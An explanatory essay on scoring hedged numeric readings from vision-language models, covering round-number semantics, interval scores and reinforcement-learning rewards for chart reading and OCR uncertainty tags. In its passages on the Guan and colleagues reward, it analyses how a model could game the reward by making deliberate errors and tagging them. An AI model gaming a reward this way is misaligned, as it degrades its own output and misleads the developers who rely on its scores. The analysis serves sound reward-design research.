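His explanation depends on what else the speaker could have said. Suppose a rough number covers everything within a tenth of it, so a rough "forty" means 36 to 44. A speaker who only wanted to give a rough idea of 38 could have said "forty", which is shorter, so someone who says "thirty-eight" must mean exactly 38. "Forty" could still be exact or rough, but before hearing anything else, a listener should think the true value is more likely to lie between 36 and 44 than to be exactly 40. *The Rationality of Round Interpretation* develops the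 same point and concludes that choosing a round number makes it significantly more probable that the speaker meant an approximation. The linguist Peter Lasersohn calls the values near enough to count a "pragmatic halo".

If this is right, a model that answers "50" has already hedged. At Krifka's level of one-tenth, "50" means 45 to 55, which includes 47.

Experiments suggest that people read a number without a hedge as exact and a number with one as a range. In *Natural language of uncertainty*, Ferson, O'Rawe and colleagues (2015) took several hundred trivia statements, varied the number and the hedge in each, and asked online workers for the smallest and largest values the phrase allowed. When the number had no hedge, 94% of 407 responses gave the same value for both, but almost none did when the hedge was "about". "Around", "approximately" and "roughly" had nearly the same effect as "about",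 so a rater has no reason to distinguish between them.

Ferson and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the width of the range from the hedge and the number. For "about 50" it gives a width of roughly seven units, or 46.5 to 53.5, so a bar of 47 barely falls inside it. For "about 47" it gives roughly three units, because 47 is less round. These are typical widths, and the responses varied widely. By the formula's margin of error, about a third of responses to "about 50" would be narrower than two units or wider than 27. Two raters relying on their own sense of "about" could easily disagree on whether "about 50" is true of this bar.

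Ferson and colleagues combined round and exact-looking numbers in their results for unhedged figures, so those results don't show whether people interpret round numbers differently. Katzir and Ariel (2026) compared the two kinds directly in *Don’t overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*. In one experiment, 236 people read sentences such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl" and decided whether, according to the speaker, there were 27 to 33 marbles. They accepted the range in 10% of cases when the number stood alone and in 86% when it followed "about". They accepted ranges hardly more often for round numbers than for numbers such as 32. A short training phase had taught these participants to associate "about" with ranges, but in a second experiment without that training, 87% still accepted "close to" as a paraphrase of "about".

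The distance in that experiment, three either way, is also the distance between 50 and 47. Most people would therefore accept that a model's answer of "about 50" allows for 47, but few would accept that an answer of "50" does.

The wording of the question can also affect a rater's judgment. When Katzir and Ariel asked one group whether a number was "a reasonable description" of the facts, people were more forgiving of slightly wrong numbers if they were round. When they asked another group whether the speaker was right, only 15% accepted a number that was off by three, and roundness made little difference. A developer who asks raters whether a reading is reasonable may therefore get different labels from one who asks whether it is right, even with the same raters and images.

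These results come from counted objects. Katzir and Ariel point out that in an earlier experiment on measured quantities, 35% to 45% of people accepted 200 as right when the true figure was 207.06. A bar's height is more like a measurement than a count, so raters may be somewhat more lenient about charts, though more than half of the people in that experiment still rejected the rounded figure.

An unhedged number can do harm if the person giving it assumes everyone knows it is approximate. Ferson and colleagues describe the Red River flood of 1997, when forecasters predicted a crest of 49 feet. Residents of North Dakota and Minnesota trusted their 52-foot dikes, but the river rose above 54 feet. The forecasters had assumed the public would understand that such predictions are uncertain. Ferson and colleagues add that putting "about" before the number might not have changed the outcome.

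A hedge on a digit, such as "probably", has no agreed meaning either. Ferson and colleagues describe a scheme that Kent proposed for intelligence reports, in which "probable" meant roughly 63% to 87% and "chances about even" meant roughly 40% to 60%. On Kent's scale, "the total is probably 1,438.50" would slightly overstate the 60% chance that the blurred digit is a 3. Few people outside narrow technical fields have adopted such schemes, so a rater can't assume that a model follows one. It is simpler to ask the model for a range or a percentage.

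### Why a precise answer looks better

A rater who understands a hedge may still prefer an answer that looks exact. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer tested how people react to precise figures in a study published in 2014. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, people who saw answers such as "2,611 miles" and "2,600 miles" judged those who gave the more precise figures to be more confident. In a second experiment, 163 people guessed the prices of goods with suggestions from an audience, some round ("$60") and some precise ("$63"). When they chose whose advice to take in later rounds, they preferred those who had given precise figures.

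The preference is for apparent confidence, not proven expertise, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* emphasises. Still, the habit isn't foolish when the adviser is a person. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's estimates tended to be more accurate when they had more significant figures, and that the number of figures revealed something about confidence that people's explicit ratings did not. A person who says 63 instead of 60 often has a reason. But a model can add a decimal place to any reading without measuring more carefully, so the same habit could mislead a rater judging a model.

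*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that precision stops being impressive when it seems unwarranted. A rater may prefer 47.13 to "about 47" if they don't know that one pixel on the chart is a quarter of a unit. A rater who knows this will be suspicious of 47.13, so it would help to show raters the size of a pixel in the chart's units.

People's idea of the speaker also affects how they interpret a number. *Context, precision, and social perception* reports that describing a 49-minute trip as "forty-nine minutes", "fifty minutes" or "around fifty minutes" gives different impressions of the speaker, depending on the setting. In *Imprecise personae*, people interpreted the same description more exactly when it came from a speaker presented as nerdy than from one presented as relaxed. These experiments didn't involve judging software, but raters who think of a model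 as a kind of calculator may take its "50" to mean exactly 50 and judge it more harshly than a colleague who said the same thing.

These studies give some reason to expect that raters will mark down hedged readings, but the evidence is indirect because none of them had people score transcriptions or chart values. A developer could easily test for the bias by giving raters the same readings with and without a hedge. If a bar is at 47 and the image can be read to within about one unit, "about 47" is at least as good an answer as "47", so raters who consistently score it lower are penalising the hedge.

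### Scoring a doubtful digit

A scoring rule can give the model a reason to hedge at the right times, whatever the raters' tastes. The simplest rule for digits gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for leaving the digit blank, and −*c* for a wrong answer, where *c* says how much worse a wrong digit is than a missing one. If the model's best candidate has probability *p*, the expected score for writing it is:

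p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

This is greater than zero, the score for a blank, whenever:

p > c / (1 + c)

This is known in pattern recognition as Chow's reject rule. With *c* = 1, the threshold is 50%, so the model should write the blurred 3, which has a probability of 60% and an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With *c* = 3, the threshold rises to 75% and the expected score for writing the 3 falls to 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should leave a gap. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess.

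The value of *c* should depend on how much harm the errors do. Suppose a bookkeeper needs one minute to check the scan when the model leaves a blank, and 30 minutes to correct a wrong total. Compared with a blank, a right digit saves one minute and a wrong one loses 29, so *c* is 29 and the threshold is about 97%. The blurred 3 alone is far below that threshold, but legible line items beside it raise the probability that it is right to 99.9%, which is enough to pass. An economist averaging thousands of invoices might set *c* at 0.2, which lowers the threshold to about 17%, and would want the model's best guess every time.

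This rule has no category for an answer like "1,438.50, though the 3 may be an 8". A rater has to score it either as a reading, with no credit for the warning, or as a blank, with no credit for the reading. Oamen and colleagues use a middle grade in part of SciFigBench. When a question rests on a false premise or asks for something the figure doesn't contain, the model gets 1 for resisting, 0.5 for hedging and 0 for going along with it. Yet in their test with blurred labels, a hedged guess counts as a fabrication, just as an unhedged one does.

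A middle grade can work for digits if a hedge lowers the stakes in both directions. Suppose that a plain answer still earns 1 or −3, while a hedged answer earns 0.5 if it is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. The expected scores are then:

| Probability of the best candidate | Plain answer | Hedged answer | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 85% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
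| 30% | −1.80 | −0.20 | 0 |

The model scores best by answering plainly when its confidence is above 83%, hedging between 50% and 83%, and leaving a gap below 50%. Hedging everything doesn't help, because hedging a clear digit loses half a point. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but any sensible scoring rule must give a correct hedged reading less credit than a correct plain one.

A list of candidates is a more informative hedge. In the business charts that Singh and colleagues tested, GPT-4o read a printed 3 as an 8 on a low-resolution chart, and an answer of "3 or 8" would have told the user exactly what to check. One way to score a list is to divide the point by its length, so that a correct pair earns a half and a correct trio a third, while a list that misses still costs *c*. For the blurred invoice digit, the expected scores are:

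| Answer | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 3 or 8 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 3, 8 or 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A harsher penalty for a wrong reading favours a longer list of possible digits, as it should. But a model that lists all ten digits can never be wrong and earns a tenth of a point without giving any information, so the rater should score that list as a blank.

### Scoring a range

A range for a bar raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Krifka, following the physicist Pierre Duhem, describes a speaker's trade-off between precision and certainty. The range "0 to 100" is useless even though it is certain to be true of any bar on the example chart.

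Forecasters have a standard way of charging for both faults, called the interval score. The model gives a range that it believes has, say, a 90% chance of containing the true value. Its score is the width of the range, plus a penalty if the truth falls outside:

score = width + (2 / α) × distance by which the range misses the truth

Lower scores are better. Here α is the chance of a miss that the chosen level allows, which is 0.1 for a 90% range, so each unit of miss costs 20. A single number counts as a range with no width. For the bar of 47:

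| Answer | Width | Miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "46 to 48" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "45 to 50" | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| "47.3" | 0 | 0.3 | 6 |
| "40 to 46" | 6 | 1 | 26 |
| "50" | 0 | 3 | 60 |
| "0 to 100" | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The range "45 to 50" narrowly beats 47.3, even though 47.3 is an excellent reading, because the bare number left no room for error. A bare 47.1 would have beaten the range, with a score of 2. A model that gives bare numbers will sometimes get lucky like this, but over many charts it will do worse than one that gives a suitable range. Suppose a model's readings scatter around the truth as the careful readers' did in the earlier example, with 95% of them within 1.2 units. Its average score is about 10 if it gives only a number, but about 2.5 if it gives the number plus or minus one.

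The factor of 20 also means that a model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its uncertainty honestly, without exaggerating its precision or playing safe with a wide range. Suppose the model has chosen a range and considers raising the upper end slightly. Each extra unit of width adds 1 to the penalty for certain, and removes 20 if the true value lies above the range. Raising the end is worthwhile as long as the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. The model should stop when 5% of the probability remains above the range and, by the same reasoning, 5% below it, which leaves the 90% range it was asked for.

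A rater can't apply the rule to "about 50" without first turning it into a numeric range. If the rater takes it as 46.5 to 53.5, the score is 7. If the rater takes "about" to mean within two units, the range is 48 to 52, which misses by one unit and scores 24. If the rater ignores the word, the score is 60. Since people differ at least that much over what "about" means, a developer should either fix the width in the scoring instructions or have the model state its range. Stating only a range loses a little information, because "about 50" suggests that values near 50 are the most likely, while "46.5 to 53.5" doesn't indicate which values are more likely. The model can avoid this by also giving a best estimate.

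"Cannot be read exactly" is harder to score. The reader already knows the limits of the axis, so it gives them no more information than "0 to 100" does, and a penalty of 100 would be fair. The penalty for "Cannot be read exactly, but between 40 and 60" would be 20.

Before averaging scores from different charts, the rater should divide each score by the length of that chart's axis, for the same reasons that favour setting the tolerance as a share of the axis.

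### What the rater can see

Both rules assume that somebody knows the right answer. For a deliberately blurred invoice, the developer has the sharp original and must decide whether to show it to the rater. A rater who sees the original can check the 3 immediately, but the digit will look obvious, so a model that wrote "3?" or left a gap may seem too cautious or incompetent. A rater who has only the blurred copy can see that the doubt is reasonable but can't tell whether the 3 is right.

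These are separate judgements, so it makes sense to collect them in order. The rater first looks at the image the model received and decides which digits the marks allow and whether a hedge is called for. The developer then reveals the original, and the rater marks the reading right or wrong. A rater who sees the original first can't make the first judgement independently, because they already know the digit is a 3.

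Such checks take time. Oamen and colleagues report that it took about 100 hours to confirm which labels in their figures to blur. They ended up with 443 targets, which works out to roughly a quarter of an hour per target, and a large training set would need far more time in total.

The exact values behind a real chart may be unavailable, and the reference answers may be people's own readings. On Singh and colleagues' chart of start-up investment, the six reference answers were 30, 40, 100, 110, 1,450 and 1,500. These are all round numbers, so the annotators were presumably estimating, much as a model does when it says "about 50". If the reference answer of 110 is within 10% of the true value, the true value could be anywhere from 100 to 122, so a rater has no good reason to fail GPT-4o's answer of 120.

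The interval score is especially sensitive to the annotator's errors. Suppose again that the true value is 47, the annotator recorded 46.5, and the model answers "46.8 to 47.4". The range is narrow and correct, so its penalty should be 0.6. Against the annotator's figure, it misses by 0.3 and the penalty is 6.6, eleven times as much. A model's score depends more on the annotator's mistakes as the model improves. The remedy is to give the reference answer a range as well, and to count a miss only when the two ranges don't overlap.

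### When raters disagree

Raters who look at the same image may still give different answers. The blind people's photographs that Wang and colleagues used come from VizWiz, which has ten crowdsourced answers for every question. In 2019, Bhattacharya and colleagues recorded reasons why these answers differ, including a poor image, too little evidence in the image, an invalid or ambiguous question, and matters of opinion.

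Wang and colleagues separated doubt that comes from the image, doubt that comes from the question, and doubt that arises only when the two are combined, for instance when a clear question could refer to more than one thing in a clear photograph. The same distinction applies to charts. If one rater reads a bar as 46 and another as 48, the doubt comes from the image, and a model should give a range. If one says 47 and the other 62, they have probably looked at different bars because the question didn't make clear which one it meant. The model should then name both bars or ask which one the user wants, rather than give a range from 47 to 62.

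Developers often settle disagreements between raters by majority vote. Suppose ten raters read the blurred invoice digit, and six say 3, three say 8 and one says 5. The developers record 3 and discard the other four answers. But the split is the raters' most useful result, because it shows roughly how much doubt the image justifies. A model that answers "3, possibly 8" describes the raters' opinions better than the reference answer does.

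Ten raters are too few to measure the doubt exactly. If 75% of all possible raters would read a 3, a group of ten would still produce six or fewer 3s more than a fifth of the time. So a 6–3–1 split can't settle whether the digit falls above or below the 75% threshold that applies when *c* = 3. But it is good evidence that the digit is doubtful, which is reason enough not to penalise a hedge. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because raters, like typists, may all choose the most likely digit. Asking them how sure they are would reveal this, whereas a vote can't.

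### A fixed tolerance, or the model's own?

Applying one fixed tolerance to every reading, hedged or not, treats all models the same, requires little rater training, and prevents a model from improving its score through clever wording. The hedge is also often lost before the reading is used. If a chart reading goes into a spreadsheet, "about 50" becomes 50, and the person who uses it later has no warning that it is three units off. In that case, a rater who ignores the hedge is judging what the user will get.

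But a fixed tolerance gives the model no credit for knowing how good its reading is. On the small chart described earlier, only 40 pixels tall, one pixel covers 2.5 units. The answer "47, give or take 3" accounts for that limit, while "47.31" claims more precision than the image allows. Any tolerance that passes one answer will pass the other. If the true value is 49, a 2% tolerance fails both, even though only the answer with a range warned the user that the reading could be off by that much.

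A rater could instead use the model's stated uncertainty as the tolerance and accept any answer whose range contains the true value. "45 to 50" then passes, "47.3" fails, and "about 50" passes if the rater allows it 3.5 units either way. The rater is then judging each answer by what the model claimed. But a model could pass every time by answering "0 to 100", and vaguer models would look more truthful than more precise ones.

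The interval score addresses the objection by penalizing wide ranges. A simpler option is to cap the width, for example by rejecting any range more than twice as wide as careful readers need. If careful readers of this bar need 46 to 48, the cap is four units, and "45 to 50" is rejected. Either way, the rater needs some idea of how precisely the image can be read, both to set the cap and to tell whether an interval score of 5 is good or bad for this particular chart. So the rater still needs a tolerance when the model states its own uncertainty, but uses it to judge whether the model was as precise as it could have been.

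The sensible course is to record the two things separately whenever the scoring allows it. With a fixed limit of one unit for this bar, and with the midpoint standing for a range, the four answers come out like this:

| Answer | Is the number close enough? | Is the stated doubt fair? |
|---|---|---|
| "47.3" | Yes | No, it leaves no room for error |
| "about 50" | No | Just about |
| "45 to 50" | Yes | Yes, though wider than it need be |
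| "cannot be read exactly" | No number given | No, the chart shows much more than this |

Like the plain 50 in the earlier example, "about 50" is an inaccurate estimate, not a hallucination. The 10% rater should not have accepted it, and the 2% rater was right to fail it but wrong to call it a hallucination. The hedge would not excuse "about 85", because 85 is too far from 47 for any ordinary meaning of "about".

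The first column allows no margin for the invoice, so a hedge is useful only if it identifies the doubtful digit and what else that digit might be.

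## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for its readings?

Developers can train a vision-language model on its own readings by reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, each answer gets a score, or *reward*, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a fixed rule or a reward model. A rule that gives hedged and unhedged answers the same reward does not encourage hedging.

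### Why guessing pays

Suppose a developer trains a model on many invoices like the one with the blurred total, where the digit has a 60% chance of being a 3. If a correct transcription earns 1 and anything else, including a gap, earns 0, the reject rule's threshold is zero and the model should always guess. In *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) blame this kind of incentive for the fluent but wrong text that models produce from damaged documents.

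A penalty for wrong answers should discourage guessing, but the training method can weaken it. Several of the systems described below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a group of answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at the blurred total, writing 3 in six of them and leaving a gap in four:

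| Digit on the original invoice | Advantage of writing 3 | Advantage of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| Another digit, wrong answers earn 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another digit, wrong answers lose 3 points | −0.82 | +1.22 |

Without a penalty, leaving a gap never has a positive advantage. With a penalty of 3 points, writing the 3 earns −0.6 on average, so the model ought to leave a gap. Yet the average advantage of writing the 3 is 0.6 × 0.82 − 0.4 × 0.82, or about +0.16, so training still favours the guess. A penalty of 30 points would give the same result, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty.

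The size of the penalty cancels out exactly only when all the guesses in a group agree. If some attempts write 8 instead, the group contains three different rewards and the size matters again. A developer can also avoid the problem by subtracting the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

Rewarding the gap can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a gap earns 0.5 and the model currently reads 40% of blurred digits correctly, though with practice it could reach 70%. At first a gap earns more on average than an attempt, so training makes attempts rarer, and the model may stop trying before it has learned to read the digits. *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in language models, GRPO and similar methods often produce biased advantages when answers can only be right or wrong and the reward for uncertainty is fixed, which makes the models either too cautious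 or overconfident.

### What lenient rules reward on a chart

A tolerance also rewards an unhedged answer. Suppose a model can narrow the value of a bar on a large chart to between 45 and 49. With a 5% tolerance, an answer of 47 is certain to pass. On a small, blurry chart, the model can only narrow the value to between 42 and 52. If every value in that range is equally likely, 47 has a 47% chance of passing, and no other answer does much better. The model should therefore write "47" both times, and a reader can't tell from the answers that the second is much less reliable.

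Accepting any range that contains the true value encourages the model to give wide ranges instead. If a model's errors follow a bell curve and 95% of its readings are within 1.2 units of the truth, a range of half a unit either way earns the reward 59% of the time. One unit either way earns it 90% of the time, two units 99.9% of the time, and "0 to 100" every time. Under GRPO, the model would probably stop widening its ranges once misses became rare, because it learns nothing from a group in which every answer succeeds. But the ranges could become wider than the user needs long before then.

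A cap on the width has a similar effect. If ranges of up to four units earn full reward, the model gets no extra reward for a narrower one, even on a large, sharp chart where it could read the bar to within half a unit. A reward based on the interval score avoids this because each extra unit of width lowers the reward.

### ChartReasoner's reward

ChartReasoner, the model that *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* introduced along with CRBench, learned from a reward that depends on the size of the error. If *d* is the relative error, the accuracy reward is:

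(1 − d / 0.02)² if d is below 0.02, and 0 otherwise

A perfect reading earns 1 point, a reading that is 1% off earns 0.25, and one that is 2% off earns nothing. The model earns another point for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

Under the paper's formula, reward falls fastest near zero error and levels off towards the 2% limit, although the paper describes the curve as gentle near zero and steeper near the limit. The formula 1 − (d / 0.02)² would match that description, and it gives 0.75 for a 1% error.

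Because the error is relative, the same mistake in pixels earns very different rewards on different bars. These are the accuracy rewards on the 400-pixel axis from 0 to 100:

| Error in placing the top | Bar of 12 | Bar of 47 | Bar of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Two pixels | 0 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Four pixels | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The drawing software's rounding can also lower the reward by shifting the bar up to half a pixel. A perfect reading of the image may then earn only 0.75 for the bar of 47 and 0.23 for the bar of 12. In such cases, the reward encourages precision that the image doesn't contain.

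The formula gives no credit for expressing doubt. "47, give or take one" earns no more than "47", and "cannot be read" in the right format earns the same single point as a wildly wrong number, so the model loses nothing by guessing. It also gets no credit for improving from 60% off to 6% off, because both errors are past the limit. It therefore helps to start with a model that already gets some answers right.

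The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL in two stages. They first used 68,500 examples of written reasoning from a larger Qwen model. They then used GRPO on 3,400 questions that Qwen2.5-VL sometimes, but not always, answered correctly. GRPO works by comparing the answers in a group, so each group needs both good and bad ones.

On CRBench, training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 60.74% to 67.06% when it wrote out its reasoning, a gain of 6.3 percentage points. But the original model scored 66.25% when it answered directly, only 0.8 points below the trained model, or about 20 of the 2,453 questions. Much of the 6.3-point gain may come from recovering the accuracy that the original model lost when it wrote out its reasoning.

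Even that small gain is uncertain. A second set of results in the same paper gives 66.00% for the trained model and 58.34% for the original with reasoning. If 66.00% is correct, the trained model did slightly worse than the original did without reasoning. The smaller model's starting score differs even more between the two sets, at 56.62% in one and 45.90% in the other.

In the second set of results, training the 7-billion-parameter model on the reasoning examples alone raised its score from 58.34% to 61.88%, and GRPO alone raised it to 64.78%. This suggests that the reward did improve readings, at least when the model reasoned first. But the training charts and the synthetic test charts came from the same automated process, so the gains may partly reflect familiarity with that kind of chart.

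### Rewarding a model for marking unreadable characters

He and colleagues did account for uncertainty in their reward for KIE-HVQA, which requires the model to transcribe clear characters, flag partly obscured ones and leave a space for unrecognisable ones. On one nutrition label, Qwen2-VL-7B gave the carbohydrate content as 54.1 g although the second digit was hidden. The trained model wrote the 5, marked the next digit as hidden, and continued with ".1g".

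The benchmark has 2,000 training examples and 400 test questions. The documents came from two existing datasets and from 200 templates of identity cards and other documents that GPT-4o generated and the researchers filled with fictional details. According to the published version, He and colleagues decided which characters were readable by cropping each damaged character and asking GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B whether it was visible. Human experts settled the disagreements. Cropping kept the rest of the word from influencing the decision. The paper also mentions a manual check of the results but does not give the number of characters checked, so some mistakes that both models shared may remain in the labels.

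The reward is a weighted sum of three scores, which compare the model's list of clear characters, its list of unclear characters and its final text with the correct versions. Each score uses the ANLS formula without the cut-off. The paper's reward formula also multiplies the sum by a factor that depends on character counts, but the accompanying pseudocode omits this factor.

Suppose the labels class the blurred 3 in the invoice total as recognisable. With equal weights and no counting factor, five possible answers would earn these rewards:

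| Answer for the blurred digit | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, flagged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3, not flagged | 0.875 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 8, flagged | 1 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.63 |
| 8, not flagged | 0.875 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.58 |
| Gap | 1 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.63 |

Omitting the flag loses as much reward as flagging the wrong digit, which strongly encourages the model to report the damage. But when the label is "recognisable", a flagged wrong digit earns the same reward as a gap, so the model should guess whenever it predicts that label, even if its best candidate has only a 30% chance of being right. When the label is "unrecognisable", only a gap earns full reward. The model therefore has to predict how the labellers classed the character, which matters more than its chance of reading it correctly.

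He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. For this they made images of words in random fonts with varying damage, and used GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to write out the reasoning for each one. They then applied GRPO with the reward above. These are the average scores out of 100 on the test:

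| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.77 | 33.73 | 26.17 | 26.56 |
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| Trained model, fine-tuning only | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| Trained model, fine-tuning and GRPO | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

The researchers describe the lead of about 28 points over GPT-4o as an improvement in "hallucination-free accuracy". The scores are average string similarities, so a score of 58.05 doesn't mean that 58% of the answers were free of hallucinations. The lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the untrained models, is 23 points.

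The comparison also seems to measure how well each model sorts characters into the required classes. GPT-4o scored only 22.78 on clear characters, lower than on unclear ones, although it did reasonably well on ordinary document-reading tests. InternVL3 scored 7.04 with 78 billion parameters and 8.18 with 8 billion, and weak visual recognition can't easily explain these scores. The trained model was trained on the required format, while the others had only the instructions. Its lead over GPT-4o was much smaller on the generated cards (14.5 points) than on the receipts (31 points), and its training data included part of the receipts' source dataset.

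The untrained Qwen model would make a better baseline, but its score is unclear. The preprint lists an 8-billion-parameter and a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL with identical figures in all 16 columns, averaging 21.53. At least one of these rows must be wrong, and neither is labeled as the 7-billion-parameter version that the researchers trained.

The most informative comparison is between rewards. He and colleagues also trained versions that earned reward only for the clear characters or only for the final text:

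| Reward used in GRPO | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear characters only | 50.64 | 44.15 | 53.34 |
| Final text only | 51.06 | 54.06 | 54.24 |
| All three parts | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 |

Before GRPO, the fine-tuned model scored 57.25 on unclear characters. If all the versions started from that model, rewarding only the clear characters lowered the score by 13 points, and rewarding only the final text improved the text but lowered the score by 3 points. So a model can get worse at reporting damage when the reward doesn't measure that. The full reward did not noticeably harm ordinary reading, since the model's scores on three standard OCR tests stayed within two points of the original model's.

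### Rewarding a model for marking its own errors

Guan and colleagues instead train their model to put an uncertainty tag around any part of the transcription that it is likely to have got wrong, whether or not the text is legible. If a letter is smudged but the model can reliably complete the word, it should leave the word untagged.

According to an online summary of *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, the researchers took text from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and damaged images of it with noise, blur, low resolution, background textures and covered patches. They ran an ordinary model on such images, compared its output with the correct text, and put tags around its errors. They then taught the model to use the tags by fine-tuning it on about 48,000 examples, and trained it further with GRPO on 107,520 images.

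Nobody had to judge legibility, because the correct text is enough to locate the errors. Whether a particular guess was wrong depends partly on luck, but this matters less in training than in a single rating, because the model can learn from thousands of similar smudges how often it gets them wrong.

The reward for a transcription is:

R = max(0, (1 − e) + λ × η × e × F)

Here *e* is the error rate of the transcription and *F* measures the quality of the tags. The factor η is normally 1, and λ is a fixed number that the researchers set at 0.9. *F* combines precision (P), the share of tagged words that are wrong, with recall (Q), the share of wrong words that have a tag:

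F = 1.25 × P × Q / (0.25 × P + Q)

This version gives more weight to precision, so unnecessary tags cost more than missing ones. For a page of 100 words, the reward works out as follows:

| Transcription | F | Reward with λ = 0.9 | Reward with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 errors, no tags | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 errors, every word tagged | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 10 errors, tagged along with 10 correct words | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
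| 10 errors, only the errors tagged | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 20 errors, only the errors tagged | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The model gains little by tagging everything. The last two rows show why λ has to be below 1. With perfect tags, the reward is 1 − (1 − λ) × e. If λ is 1, the reward doesn't depend on the error rate e, so a model could misspell half the page on purpose, tag every misspelling and still earn full reward. If λ is 0.9, each additional error lowers the reward slightly, even when it is tagged perfectly.

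When the other tags are perfect, this guarantees that an extra error lowers the reward. It doesn't in general, although the summary says it does. For example, the page with 10 errors and no tags earns 0.90. If the model deliberately gets one more word wrong and tags it, accuracy falls to 0.89, but *F* rises from 0 to 0.33 and the reward rises to about 0.92. A model that can't find its real errors can therefore raise its reward by adding an error and tagging it. The early fine-tuning probably helps to prevent this by teaching the model to tag reasonably well before GRPO starts.

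For the finished model, λ = 0.9 appears to be just low enough to keep deliberate errors from increasing the total reward. The model's tagging results imply that making an error deliberately and tagging it would recover about 94% of the reward lost in accuracy. With λ = 1, it would recover about 105%, for a small net gain in reward.

The experiments agree. When the researchers set λ to 1, the tags seemed to improve, but the transcription got worse. F1 is the usual version of *F*, with equal weight on precision and recall:

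| Setting | F1 of the tags | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 0.685 | 0.839 |
| λ = 1 | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| η always 1 | 0.577 | 0.782 |
| More weight on recall | 0.558 | 0.814 |

A developer who looked only at the tags would have chosen λ = 1. The model could also collect reward by tagging a word and skipping the rest of the line, because words it leaves out next to a tag count as tagged errors. To discourage this, the factor η falls to one half when the lengths of the transcription and the correct text differ too much.

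With the standard settings, the 7-billion-parameter model tagged its errors far better than the alternatives did. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs.

| System | F1 of the tags | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.039 | 0.734 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.163 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.205 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, marks from output entropy | 0.410 | 0.840 |
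| Five models compared with one another | 0.491 | 0.826 |
| Trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.638 | 0.798 |
| Trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.685 | 0.839 |

The commercial models hadn't trained on these tags, so their low scores don't show how well newer or specially trained versions could do. The comparison with entropy is more useful, because it involves a model of the same size and nearly the same accuracy. Training evidently produced better warnings than marking the words where the model's probabilities were spread out.

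The trained model still failed to tag 38% of its errors. Its recall was 0.620, which together with the F1 implies a precision of about 0.77. In 1,000 words, it would make about 161 errors and tag 100 of them, along with 31 correct words. Someone who checked only the tagged words would miss the other 61 errors.

Book text also gives a model more context than an invoice total does, and the damage to the images was artificial, so these results are weak evidence of how well the tags would work on digits in old or badly scanned records.

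### Legibility or reliability?

The two training targets often call for different marks:

| Case | Mark for legibility to an observer | Mark for the model's own reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Smudged letter that the rest of the word settles | Flag | No tag |
| Digit under a stamp that the line items settle | Gap | No tag |
| Blurred 3 with a probability of 60% | Flag, if labelled recognisable | Probably no tag |
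| Clear *avejas* that the model changes to *abejas* | No flag | Tag |

An archivist needs the legibility marks because they show which parts of the text come from the page and which from inference. They resemble the dots and brackets that editors of inscriptions use, and they stay the same when someone switches to a better model, because the page hasn't changed.

Someone looking for errors in a transcription needs reliability tags. Legibility flags would send them to many smudged words that the model had read correctly, and would miss places where it had changed clear text. Reliability tags can in principle avoid both problems. Lee and colleagues found signs that a model registers altered spelling internally even when it corrects the word, so it may be possible to train a model to tag such corrections.

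Under Guan and colleagues' reward, the model would do best to leave the total with the blurred 3 untagged, even though its reading has a 40% chance of being wrong. Tagging another word raises *F* on average only if that word's chance of being wrong is greater than *F* divided by 1.25. The finished model's *F* is about 0.73, so it should tag a word only when the chance of an error is above about 58%.

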